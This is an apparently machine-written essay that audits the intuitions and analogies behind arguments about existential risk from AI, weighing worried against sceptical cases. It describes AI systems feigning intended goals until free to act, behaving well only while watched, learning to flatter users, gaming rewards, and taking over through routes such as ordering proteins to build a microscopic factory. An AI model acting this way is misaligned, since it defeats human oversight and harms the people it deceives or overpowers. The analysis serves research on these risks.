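# Testing the intuitions behind arguments about AI risk

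## What intuitions do in an argument, and when they can be trusted

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who study this risk disagree widely about how large it is, and they cannot settle the matter by counting past cases because no such catastrophe has happened. Those who think the risk is large and those who think it is small both rely partly on intuitions, which are judgements that simply seem right to them. One example is that a very capable machine would try to keep running, and another is that a machine is a tool and tools do not want anything. The arguments depend heavily on some of these intuitions and hardly at all on others.

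### The argument and the reply

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at the AI Impacts project, set out the argument for worrying about AI in order to look for holes in it. The argument runs roughly as follows. Suppose that companies build AI systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. These systems will probably pursue goals, because goal-directed systems are worth money and because training may produce them whether or not anyone intends it. Their goals will probably be bad for people, because nobody knows how to specify human goals or how to put a chosen goal into a trained system, and because very many goals give a system reason to take control of resources (a claim called instrumental convergence). Systems that are more capable than people and have conflicting goals could take control of the future, quickly or gradually. That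 future would probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.

The basic sceptical reply, again following Grace, is that a system can be useful without pursuing anything single-mindedly, as an employee can do a job well by keeping to the rules of the role. Customers dislike destructive side effects, so market incentives work against single-minded systems as well as for them. A system that learns from plenty of human examples will pick up something close to human values, and that may be good enough, since people already live among others whose values differ from their own. Nobody has quantified how strong the dangerous pressures are or how strong they would have to be to cause a disaster, and the conclusion does not follow until somebody does.

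Grace offers these points as gaps that somebody may be able to fill. This is a weaker claim than saying that the danger is small, as other sceptics do, often on grounds of common sense.

An *intuition* is a judgement that seems true to the person making it without a stated argument or measurement behind it. For example, Grace writes that for the things AI has learned so far, the distance between the learned version and the real thing is "intuitively small". An *intuition pump*, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is a thought experiment designed to draw out a particular intuition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, made one by imagining a machine that has every human value except a dislike of boredom, and that might therefore fill the future with a single perfect moment, repeated forever. Grace responds with another, comparing a child who draws a face from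 memory and may forget the nose with an image generator trained on photographs, which almost never does.

An *implicit premise* is one that an argument needs but its author does not state. The worried argument assumes that the kind of goal-directedness buyers pay for is the same kind that makes a system try to acquire everything it can, but the outline above does not state this. The sceptical reply also implicitly assumes that harmful side effects will show up in time and fall on the customer, because market pressure can only discourage side effects that do both. A *decisive premise* is one whose removal or reversal changes the conclusion. The premise that slightly wrong values lead to disaster is decisive, because if it is false, imperfect training is no longer a reason to expect the worst. The speed of a machine takeover is not decisive, because a gradual loss of control would support the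 same conclusion.

### Varying the story

Dennett coined "intuition pump" in *The milk of human intentionality* (1980) as a criticism of the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagines himself shut in a room while people outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he cannot read. He uses an English rule book to choose which Chinese symbols to send back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle finds it "quite obvious" that he understands none of the Chinese (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*). He argues that a computer running a program has nothing that he lacks in the room, so it understands nothing either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates a narrow conclusion, that programming a computer may make it appear to understand but can never give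 it real understanding, from a much broader one, that human minds are not information-processing systems.

Dennett later insisted that the term "intuition pump" was not an insult. In an interview chapter that Brockman (1996) published as *Intuition Pumps*, he counts Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon among the pumps, and says that they are stories, not arguments, and produce an "Aha!" rather than a conclusion. Readers need a way to tell good pumps from bad ones. The essay *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* collects Dennett's answer from several books. His method, which he took from Douglas Hofstadter, his co-editor on *The Mind's I* (1981), is to treat the story as a device with many settings and "turn all the knobs". If the verdict stays the same when details that ought not to matter are changed, the story may have identified something real, but if it flips, those details were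 producing it.

Hofstadter and Dennett found at least five "knobs", or features that can be varied, on the Chinese Room, including the system's material, the accuracy of the simulation, its size, the sort of being inside, and how fast that being works. If a mindless sorting machine takes Searle's place, there is no longer anybody in the room whose ignorance of Chinese seems to settle the matter. Dennett's favourite knob is the level of description. Searle directs attention to a man shuffling symbols. If the description instead covers the whole system, and everything a program must keep track of to hold a conversation, it is no longer obvious that nothing there understands Chinese.

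A dispute over wording illustrates the same point. Hofstadter thought Searle's phrase "bits of paper" led readers to underestimate the size of the program by many orders of magnitude, but in his commentary he misquoted it as "a few slips". Searle protested that the change misrepresented his whole argument. Dennett replied that if such a small change can determine whether a thought experiment works, everyone whose intuitions are at stake should know that.

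Testing an intuition by changing a story's details has limits. Dennett concluded only that Searle had failed to show that understanding was impossible for AI programs, not that the programs of the day understood anything. Searle changed details too, replying that the man would still know no Chinese if he memorised the entire rule book and worked outdoors. Somebody also has to judge which details should not matter. When two stories both survive the test but support opposite conclusions, Dennett asks whether either intuition predicts or explains anything, and he distrusts one that does neither.

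Yudkowsky's story about missing boredom and Grace's comparison with faces each hold fixed a detail that could change the reader's intuition. In Yudkowsky's story, that detail is the size of the error, since he removes a value entirely. When Grace instead imagines a machine that rates satisfaction slightly too high relative to joy, the outcome seems less catastrophic. In Grace's comparison, the detail is how hard the system searches. An image generator produces a typical face and stops, but a system acting on learned values might look for whatever scores highest by them, and such a search tends to end up where the learned values are most wrong. Similarly, the image that a network rates most face-like of all may not resemble any person. So neither example settles whether nearly right values are good enough.

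### When experience makes an intuition trustworthy

Many intuitions about AI come from years of work rather than from stories. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examine when such judgements deserve trust. Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition fails, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others in whom it succeeds. They report that they expected to disagree but mostly agreed. On their account, skilled intuition is a form of recognition in which a cue in the situation calls up an answer from memory. This can work only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the person has had the opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

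A fire commander's sense that a building is about to collapse meets both conditions. A trader's sense that a share is cheap fails the regularity condition, because the price already reflects any public information that would predict it. Long-range political forecasting fails too. The experts in Philip Tetlock's long study did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein class the task as one of practically zero validity. They also warn that confidence is a poor guide, since it tends to depend on how consistent the information is rather than how good it is. Expertise is also uneven within a profession, which they call fractionated expertise. An auditor may be excellent on accounts receivable and weak on signs of fraud, without noticing the difference.

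Kahneman and Klein do not discuss machine learning, but their conditions can easily be applied to it. A researcher changes a setting, starts a training run, and sees within hours or days whether the model's error falls. After hundreds of runs, the researcher's hunch that a run is about to fail is probably worth something. Hunches about what models will be able to do in three years are less reliable, because feedback arrives late and a researcher gets few rounds of it in a career. Nobody has had any feedback on hunches about whether systems more capable than people would seize control, and skill in training models does not make those hunches trustworthy. This is an equally good reason to discount an eminent researcher's intuition whether the researcher finds the danger absurd or obvious.

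Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments where this happens, along with his example of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and he spread the disease because he did not wash his hands in between. Feedback in AI research may mislead people towards either confidence or alarm. Grace takes seriously the possibility that a system might understand its situation and feign the intended goals until it is free to act on its own. If training ever produces such a system, every test in which it behaves well will strengthen a false intuition that it is safe. Conversely, a safety researcher who expects misbehaviour may keep adjusting a test scenario until the model misbehaves, and then feel confirmed by a result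 that, like the physician, they helped to produce.

People can judge an unprecedented event if the parts of the forecast have precedents. An engineer can predict that an unbuilt bridge will fall by applying principles that have held up on other bridges. Some parts of a forecast about AI have precedents. Researchers can watch how trained systems behave when a goal and an instruction conflict, and can see how far learned preferences drift from the intended ones. Other parts have none, such as how a system behaves once people can no longer correct it. Waiting provides little feedback on those parts, because neither side expects a catastrophe from systems weaker than the ones in dispute.

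### An experiment on philosophers

Philosophers judge imaginary cases as part of their work, but they get no feedback on their verdicts, which is a bad sign by Kahneman and Klein's conditions. To test how steady such verdicts are, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman showed moral dilemmas in varying order to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. They reported in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) that order shifted the answers of all three groups by similar amounts.

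*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* reports a later attempt to remove the effect, with 497 participants who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two versions of the trolley problem on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. In Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. In the other version, someone saves the five by putting one person in the boxcar's path, either with a shove (Push) or through a trapdoor (Drop). Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster that threatened 800 people. One would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saved nobody. Half of the participants read how many people each option would save, and the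 other half read how many would die. A random half of all participants also received instructions to reflect and to consider other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

| Judgement | Group | One presentation | The other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch equally good or bad | All participants | 24% (Switch first) | 45% (Push first) |
| Drop and Switch equally good or bad | All participants | 46% (Switch first) | 70% (Drop first) |
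| Push or Drop equal to Switch | Professors specialising in ethics | 26% (Switch first) | 56% (Switch second) |
| Prefers the risky option | Philosophers | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |
| Prefers the risky option | Non-philosophers | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |

Telling people to reflect roughly doubled the time they spent on the trolley cases but did not shrink the effects of order or wording. Those effects were also no smaller among people who were familiar with the problems, called themselves experts on them, or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. The ethicists' row covers only 99 people, so their apparently larger shift may be noise, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no level of expertise at which the effects became smaller.

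Some considerations favor trusting experts' intuitions. Some participants may have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the change of answer reasonable, although experts who know the puzzle should be the least likely to read it that way. Philosophers' support for principles was also more stable than their verdicts on cases. In 2012, their support for the doctrine of double effect (that using a death as a means is worse than causing one as a side effect) was 46% or 62%, depending on the order of the cases. In the later experiment the figures were 59% and 62%, no real difference. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. They found a significant effect in both groups overall, but one simple contrast between saving and killing swayed only the laypeople. Wiegmann conceded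 that this last result would not remain significant after correcting for the number of effects they had tested.

All of this concerns moral judgments, and predictions about machines may be more or less stable than those. Still, someone who reads the example of the missing boredom before that of the missing nose may well reach a different view from someone who reads them in the opposite order, and thinking harder does not reliably prevent this.

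### What an unformalised judgement may know

Still, some judgements are worth keeping even when they lack a proof. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified the cues they were using. Some of these cues were not in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme. Rejecting the nurses' judgements at the outset because they could not give arguments for them would have meant losing knowledge that saved lives.

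An AI researcher's unease about a training method could be the same kind of knowledge, and so could an engineer's sense that a frightening scenario leaves out how hard it is to make anything work. But the nurses could check their intuitions against blood tests. When someone with relevant experience has an intuition they can't explain, it therefore makes sense to ask what cues prompted it, and then to look for a way to check it.

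Formal methods also depend on judgement. The clearest formal idea of a goal-directed system is the utility maximiser, which always does whatever scores best by one fixed measure of value. Many worrying conclusions follow for such a system. But exact maximisation requires more computation than any physical machine can do, as Grace points out, so every real system is at best an approximation. People still have to judge whether a given system comes close enough for the conclusions to apply. Statistical prediction depends on judgement too. In a review of 136 studies that Kahneman and Klein cite, mechanical formulas did better than human judges in about half and worse in only 8. But a formula needs a trustworthy list of variables, a measurable outcome and a body of similar cases, and there are no similar cases for human extinction by AI.

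One of their examples suggests how intuition and formal method can work together. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality-test profiles, then fitted a simple equation to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They contained only the clinicians' own knowledge but applied it the same way every time. Writing a judgement down as a formula can therefore preserve the knowledge behind it while removing some of the noise.

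### The audit procedure

The same idea works for arguments, and a worried argument and a sceptical one can go through the same four steps.

1. Write out the premises, including those that the author left unstated. How finely to cut is a matter of choice. Grace's outline has three main steps, while the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided a similar argument into six premises and gave each a probability.
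2. Find the decisive premises by removing or reversing each one and checking whether the conclusion survives. Where several premises offer separate routes to the same conclusion, as fast and gradual takeover do, knocking out one of them changes little.
3. Ask what supports each decisive premise. It may be a measurement, a proof, a record of similar cases, an expert's trained judgement or a story. For a judgement, ask about regularity and feedback. For a story, turn the knobs.
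4. Choose a test that fits the kind of claim. A claim about what any agent of a certain type must do calls for a theorem, and a claim about what training produces calls for an experiment. A claim about the next few years can become a forecast that somebody later scores. Where two informed people read the same evidence differently, they may have to work out together what would change their minds.

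The premise that slightly wrong values lead to disaster is decisive, but so far it is supported only by a story about boredom and opposed by a comparison to faces. Both depend on how large the error is and how hard the system searches, and researchers can vary both factors in existing systems. They could train models on people's preferences, have the models search increasingly hard for outcomes that score well, and record how hard the models are searching when the same people begin to dislike the results. This would replace the story and the comparison with measurements, at least for systems whose results people can still judge.

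## Stories and analogies that support the worried case

People who think advanced AI is dangerous often tell the same few stories. A machine told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclips. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans invented contraception. Someone who plays chess against a much stronger opponent will lose, even though nobody can predict which move will beat them. Gorillas now survive only where humans let them. A fifth example, that a first failure allows no second try, is closer to a claim than a story, but its defenders often illustrate it with space probes.

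A useful check is to delete each story and see whether an argument is left. If one is, the story was an illustration, and a flaw in it does little harm. Otherwise, the story is the evidence, and Dennett's test of varying its details matters a great deal.

### The literal-minded optimizer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the paperclip maximizer famous in *Superintelligence* (2014). A factory gives a very capable AI the single goal of making as many paperclips as it can, and the AI converts first the Earth and then more and more of the universe into paperclips. Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, gives an example with a nobler goal, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within hours it has read the medical literature and come up with millions of untested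 compounds. It then takes only weeks to give every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the quickest way to run the trials.

Both stories support the premise that any goal people can write down leaves out most of what they care about, and that a powerful optimizer will sacrifice whatever is missing. Russell has also argued for this without a story. Suppose the objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables that describe the world. The optimizer has no reason to protect the other *n* − *k*, and it will push any of them to an extreme if that raises the score even slightly. If the objective omits people's health, they could lose it this way. Small systems already behave like this. Thorstad describes an agent that put a bucket over its head because its designers rewarded it for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes in view.

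He objects that the cancer story assumes programmers must reduce a goal to a simple formula. Nobody has to do that with a language model, which was trained on a great deal of text about what people mean and what they consider wrong. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would give all living humans tumours to speed up the research. It refused, on the grounds that the point was to save lives and end suffering.

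This is thin evidence about behaviour. It is one conversation, the model had nothing to act on, and he named the atrocity himself, whereas the trouble in Russell's story comes from a plan that nobody thought to ask about. But it does show that a machine can identify the purpose of a request.

The usual reply is that understanding a wish is different from caring about it. A con man understands his victims' wishes very well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, argues in *The Problem* that a system can answer an ethics test exactly as its developers would like without having human values. Even *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, which largely defends current training methods, concedes that a model could memorise its developer's statement of values word for word and still play hostile characters from its training text. But it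 argues that later training can tie understanding to behaviour. For example, some models recognise that a distressed user is expressing a delusion and gently steer the user away from it.

Sometimes models encourage the delusion instead, and the two sides explain this differently. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares discuss it in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think training has given models something like an urge to flatter, because the training data fit "do what helps the user" and "do what makes the user say it helped" equally well, and models learned the second. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* attributes the behavior to the training objective, since companies wanted models that people enjoy talking to and got them. To help separate these explanations, trainers could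 stop rewarding flattery in some kinds of conversation and check whether it also fades in the others. This would be a better test of what a model cares about than asking it what it would do.

Changing the details of the paperclip story shows which ones matter. The size of the goal matters less than one might expect. Bostrom points out that a machine that wants exactly a million paperclips can never be quite certain it has counted correctly, so it may keep acquiring resources to check. A deadline matters more. Grace observes that someone who cares mostly about winning their current timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources to invest in better play. Having other values matters too. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The story ends in catastrophe only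 if the machine has one long-range goal and doesn't care much about anything that conflicts with it.

Some of the most worried writers no longer rely on this story. MIRI says that developers are not on track to cause a "be careful what you wish for" catastrophe, because they are far from being able to give a superintelligence any goal they choose. So Thorstad's objection weakens Russell's example and the simple picture of a hard-coded goal, but it does not affect the claim that training will give the system some other goal that nobody asked for.

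### Evolution and contraception

The main support for that claim is a comparison with human evolution. Natural selection in effect optimised for one thing, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, directly or through relatives. But the people it produced want good food, sex, friendship and many other things, and hardly any of them want to maximise copies of their genes. Yudkowsky made the point early, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, and remarked that creatures who cared only about fitness would not bother with sex with birth control.

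*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses squirrels to explain how an AI's goals could diverge from its training target. A squirrel could in theory hoard nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and have offspring in spring. But such a plan takes a sophisticated brain, and the ancestors of squirrels had to survive winters before they had one, so selection produced a compulsion to hoard instead. The human taste for sugar has a similar origin, and it was a good guide to nutrition until people learned to make junk food. Gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its score, also tends to keep whatever works soonest. On this account, a trained system will want things that merely went along with its training target, and it will abandon the target when new options appear.

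The best-known objection comes from Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI's abilities that safety methods fail to keep up with. Evolution adjusted genomes, whereas a developer adjusts the network itself. Each genome built a brain, which then learned for a lifetime from its own internal rewards, and genetic fitness was not one of them. Each person also learns afresh, so a hunter-gatherer and a city-dweller are two separate training runs rather than one system trained in one environment and released into another.

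Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, add that a genome holds very little of the information in a brain, so evolution can shape motives only coarsely. They prefer to compare gradient descent with human learning rather than with evolution. You can be fairly sure that a child raised in a culture that universally condemns lending money at interest will condemn it too.

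Pope uses the same two-level picture to explain why human abilities rose so suddenly. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most species, everything the brain learned is lost at death. Once culture let humans pass on even a ten-thousandth of it, their knowledge could grow about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers have no comparable source of untapped learning, because they already use most of their computing to train one large model. Pope compares the worriers to carmakers who fear that their cars will explode because a rival's did, even though the rival was run by insane space clowns who used landmines as hubcaps.

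In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if human abilities had grown slowly and steadily, and humans had consciously pursued genetic fitness, everybody would count that as reassuring about AI. He concludes that what actually happened must be at least some evidence for worry.

This is correct, but it leaves open how strong the evidence is. Let *M* be the claim that training gives AI systems goals far from the intended ones, and *E* the fact that humans do not pursue genetic fitness. Observing *E* multiplies the odds of *M* by P(*E* | *M*) / P(*E* | not *M*). On Pope's account, selection through genomes made *E* almost inevitable whatever is true of AI. With made-up values of 0.99 and 0.95 for the two probabilities, the ratio is 1.04, so *E* barely changes the odds. Observing that humans do pursue genetic fitness would have had probabilities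 of 0.01 and 0.05, and would have cut the odds to a fifth. So Mowshowitz can be right that a different history would have been very reassuring, and Pope nearly right that we learn little from the real one.

Mowshowitz has a better reply about fresh training runs. If a person's values depend so heavily on the details of what they learned from, the same may be true of AI systems, and developers keep changing the data, the methods and the system's abilities all at once. He also sees a parallel to culture in AI systems that contribute to AI research, a feedback loop that Pope accepts could lead to very fast progress. More recently, readers of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* have asked whether models that reason at length before answering bring back the two-level structure, with the chain of reasoning in the role of a lifetime. One reader answered that training can act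 on the contents of the reasoning, whereas evolution had no access to what an animal experienced, and that the model keeps what it has learned when a chain ends.

The evolution story is less worrying if a breeder replaces natural selection. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* uses the example of dogs, whose breeders controlled which behaviour was rewarded. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and the exceptions are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression. This is only partly reassuring, because the same essay also describes imaginary superintelligent dogs who replace humanity with owners who play with them more.

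The lesson of the evolution story also depends on how one measures evolution's success. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts human intelligence as a huge success by evolution's own measure, since there are so many humans. Soares disagrees in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He argues that parents would still love their children if the children gave up their genomes, so parents don't love them for their genes. He adds that a small difference between two goals tends to grow when someone pursues one of them to the extreme. Because the story's lesson changes with the choice of breeder or measure of success, the story alone cannot support a confident conclusion.

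Part of the argument does not depend on evolution. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that when you optimise something very complex until it scores well, you learn that it scores well but not how, so you cannot say much about what it will do in unfamiliar conditions. Evolution is one example of this. The general argument supports uncertainty about what a trained system wants, but not the book's much stronger claim, which Barnett and colleagues quote, that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Yudkowsky and Soares need further arguments for that, such as the claim that most possible goals would be bad for people. They know that evolution and gradient descent differ. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* they say that love and friendship evolved because of conditions that gradient descent lacks, and they take this as one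 more reason to worry.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also has a good example of when to stop using a comparison. Most wars kill or wound fewer than a million people, which is a sensible starting point for predicting the next war. But it would be absurd to estimate casualties this way for a current war, when reports are available. Likewise, AI systems now exist, and researchers can see what they learn. For example, an agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned to collect keys, and when keys were plentiful it ignored the chests. Thorstad, who describes this example, objects that such cases come from very simple systems.

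A natural next step is to run the same kind of test on increasingly large models and see whether the gap between target and behaviour shrinks or grows. Pope proposes a similar test. He lists eight methods for making models behave and eleven recent advances in capability, which gives 88 possible pairs, and suggests picking a pair at random to see whether the advance makes the method work less well. Mowshowitz would reply that success at roughly today's level of ability is weak evidence about much higher levels, so the trend matters more than any single result.

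### The stronger chess player

Russell uses a chess comparison to address whether a system with bad goals could defeat people who want to stop it. Chess programs running on a laptop now beat every human. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he asks people to think of the world as a larger board, on which machines may one day make the better moves. MIRI adds that Stockfish, the top chess program, captures pieces because that helps it win, not because it hates anybody.

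The comparison also answers the common complaint that nobody has explained how an AI would beat humanity. A player who could predict the program's winning moves would play as well as the program. Yudkowsky does describe one route in *AGI Ruin*, in which the system emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins into the beginnings of a microscopic factory. He offers this as a lower bound because he thinks a smarter mind would find something at least as good.

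People can predict the result of a chess game without predicting the moves because the players have ratings. Under the Elo system, a player facing an opponent rated *D* points higher has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)), which is about 9% for a gap of 400 points and 1% for a gap of 800. These predictions are based on a great many games played under the same rules. We have no such record of contests between AI systems and governments or armies, so anyone who applies the chess story to them has to assume the gap in ability that the story illustrates.

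Starting positions matter as well. If the program starts without its queen, a strong grandmaster with plenty of time becomes the favourite. Grace finds a gap here in the basic case, which assumes that a lead in intelligence will eventually overcome any disadvantage in money, allies, legal standing or trust. She knows of no reason to think so. Some tasks also leave little room to be better than people. Nobody can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, and AI probably cannot forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. MIRI thinks the weaker side is worse off in the world than on the board, because the world allows so many more moves that defenders could foresee a hundred kinds of attack and still miss the one used against them.

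The most important detail is probably how much thinking the machines can do. At minimum, MIRI pictures a superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, which gives them about two hundred years of thought every week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, much as a car a hundred times faster would not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster. Grace pictures an AI only somewhat smarter than one person, and argues that it should not be expected to outdo a whole society at making weapons. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. She would agree that systems as capable as a million human civilisations could probably take over. MIRI and Grace are describing different amounts of thinking, and the chess analogy doesn't show which amount will arrive first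 or how much warning people will get in between.

A person can foresee losing to the chess program Stockfish without foreseeing its moves, and the same principle can hold outside chess. Applying it to AI requires measuring how large an advantage greater intelligence gives. Researchers could set AI systems against people in contests such as attacking and defending a computer network, and give the people more and more staff, time or inside knowledge until the sides are even. This would at least show how much of these resources it takes to offset greater intelligence. It would not show that a real system would try to defeat people outside such contests. Stockfish plays to win because its designers built it for a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and the chess analogy assumes the same conflict between AI and people.

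### Gorillas and humans

Russell calls his second comparison the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of today's gorillas unintentionally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now have only the future that humans allow them. Bostrom makes the same comparison in *Superintelligence*. This analogy provides most of the support for the premise that the more intelligent species ends up in control, because humans are the only species that has ever gained this kind of control.

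Grace thinks the gorilla story misidentifies the cause of human power. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average person in modern America who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his power to a huge stock of shared knowledge and a society that coordinates well, and hardly at all to his own intelligence. Intelligence also gives a smaller advantage within a society than the gorilla story suggests. Americans with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Nor is it clear that more intelligent species generally defeat less intelligent ones, since elephants have not defeated gnats.

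She doubts that this correction makes people much safer, because AI systems can read most of what humanity has written and are probably better than people at absorbing it and at coordinating. But if power comes mostly from one's place in a society, an AI system's power will depend on whether people pay it, listen to it, and let it own things, so these become the conditions to watch. A system whose wages go to its owner may become very clever without becoming powerful.

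Analogies to other animals support different conclusions. MIRI uses horses to answer the suggestion that a superintelligence would keep people around to trade with. Once humans had cars, they stopped "trading" with horses and turned many of the surplus ones into glue. Dogs did far better because people like them, and people mostly leave gnats alone because they are rarely in the way. How the weaker species fares depends on what the stronger one wants and how much of a burden the weaker one is, and neither can be inferred from a difference in intelligence.

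Gorillas also had no influence over what humans would come to value, while developers have at least some influence over what AI systems value. On the other hand, gorillas never gave humans access to anything. Companies deliberately give AI systems access to the world because, as MIRI says, a system buried in the ground with no connections would be useless. A record of that access would be better evidence than a comparison with any animal. It would show how much money AI systems can spend without approval, which machines and accounts they control, and whether more capable models gain more access than their owners meant to give them.

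### Only one try

The last premise needs a story least. Yudkowsky and Soares call the central difficulty "the gap between before and after", in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote. Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everybody or to resist correction. After it, the AI could succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but those ideas have to work after it. It is close to true by definition that if such systems are coming at all, there must be a first one, and that if the first one tries to kill everybody and succeeds, nobody will be left to fix the mistake.

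People disagree about how much engineers can learn before the first critical try. A commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes a complaint by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, that Yudkowsky conflates two claims. One is that the first critical try has to succeed. The other, which Christiano denies, is that engineers can learn nothing from earlier failures and experiments.

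Barnett and colleagues make the same point by describing a gradual change. Microsoft is hard to shut down but cannot take over the world, and they expect AI systems to spend a long time in that middle range, where people can notice and correct problems. They point to the progression from GPT-1 to GPT-5, during which OpenAI made its models far more controllable by releasing them, observing what went wrong and fixing it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, similarly says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that safeguards can evolve along with the models.

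Yudkowsky and Soares address speed with an analogy that Barnett and colleagues also report. If you tried to enslave dragons, it would hardly matter how slowly they grew up, because the adults would still band together and roast you. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows anything about raising dragons. The space-probe comparison in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* is better because space probes exist. Engineers include an antenna so that they can send new software after launch, but they still lose probes because some failures cut off the means of repair. They also learn from earlier probes, and many missions succeed, so the comparison supports extreme care more than despair.

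The most serious reply is that a model may behave well only because bad behaviour has no real chance of success. MIRI argues that you learn nothing about whether somebody would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Even if progress is gradual, a new model might be only slightly more capable than the last one and still be the first with a real chance of success. If the earlier model behaved well because it had no such chance, its good behaviour is little evidence of how its successor will behave.

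"Nothing" is too strong, though. Plenty of systems will have partial opportunities, such as a chance to copy themselves or to mislead a supervisor, and if they want power, some will probably act on these opportunities clumsily. The reassuring view holds only if these clumsy attempts come first and people fix the cause instead of teaching the systems to hide better.

Developers could collect evidence on this with every new model. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* imagines a company that learns to detect and repair the faults of one model, then scales up to a superintelligence on which the same methods fail. A company could check for a milder version of this failure by applying the safety methods it developed on one model, unchanged, to the next and counting the faults they miss. It would favour Leike's view if the count stayed low over many generations, but a count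 that rose with ability would suggest that the last repair before the jump to superintelligence will not be enough, even if earlier repairs worked well.

### Putting corporations in place of AI

Grace tests the whole argument by replacing AI systems with corporations. Most of the steps carry over. Nobody knows how to match corporations' goals exactly to human goals, and corporations can do things no individual can and gather power and resources. By the same reasoning, they should have ended human control of the future, but people treat them as a serious and manageable problem.

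A worried reader will reply that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or talk to the press, and that corporations are not that much smarter than their rivals and pursue their goals inconsistently. Grace responds that the argument should then mention these differences, since it must depend heavily on them. It would also depend on how consistently AI systems will pursue their goals, how far ahead they will plan, how much of the world's thinking they will do, and for whom. She finds little support for the usual assumptions about these questions, or for the idea that AI would improve itself at great speed, since a feedback loop can run slowly.

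She is still worried. She guesses that enough of these uncertainties could turn out badly to make existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anybody could find it overwhelmingly likely. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon.

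## Appeals to common sense that support the sceptical case

Sceptics tell fewer stories than worried writers do and more often appeal to claims that seem too obvious to need support, such as that a toaster will never come to life, or that people would unplug a machine that started killing them. These remarks appear mostly in interviews and opinion pieces, where nobody has to list premises. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tried to make up for this by writing out three popular sceptical arguments step by step. They do not claim that any particular critic holds every premise.

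### Machines have no evolved drives

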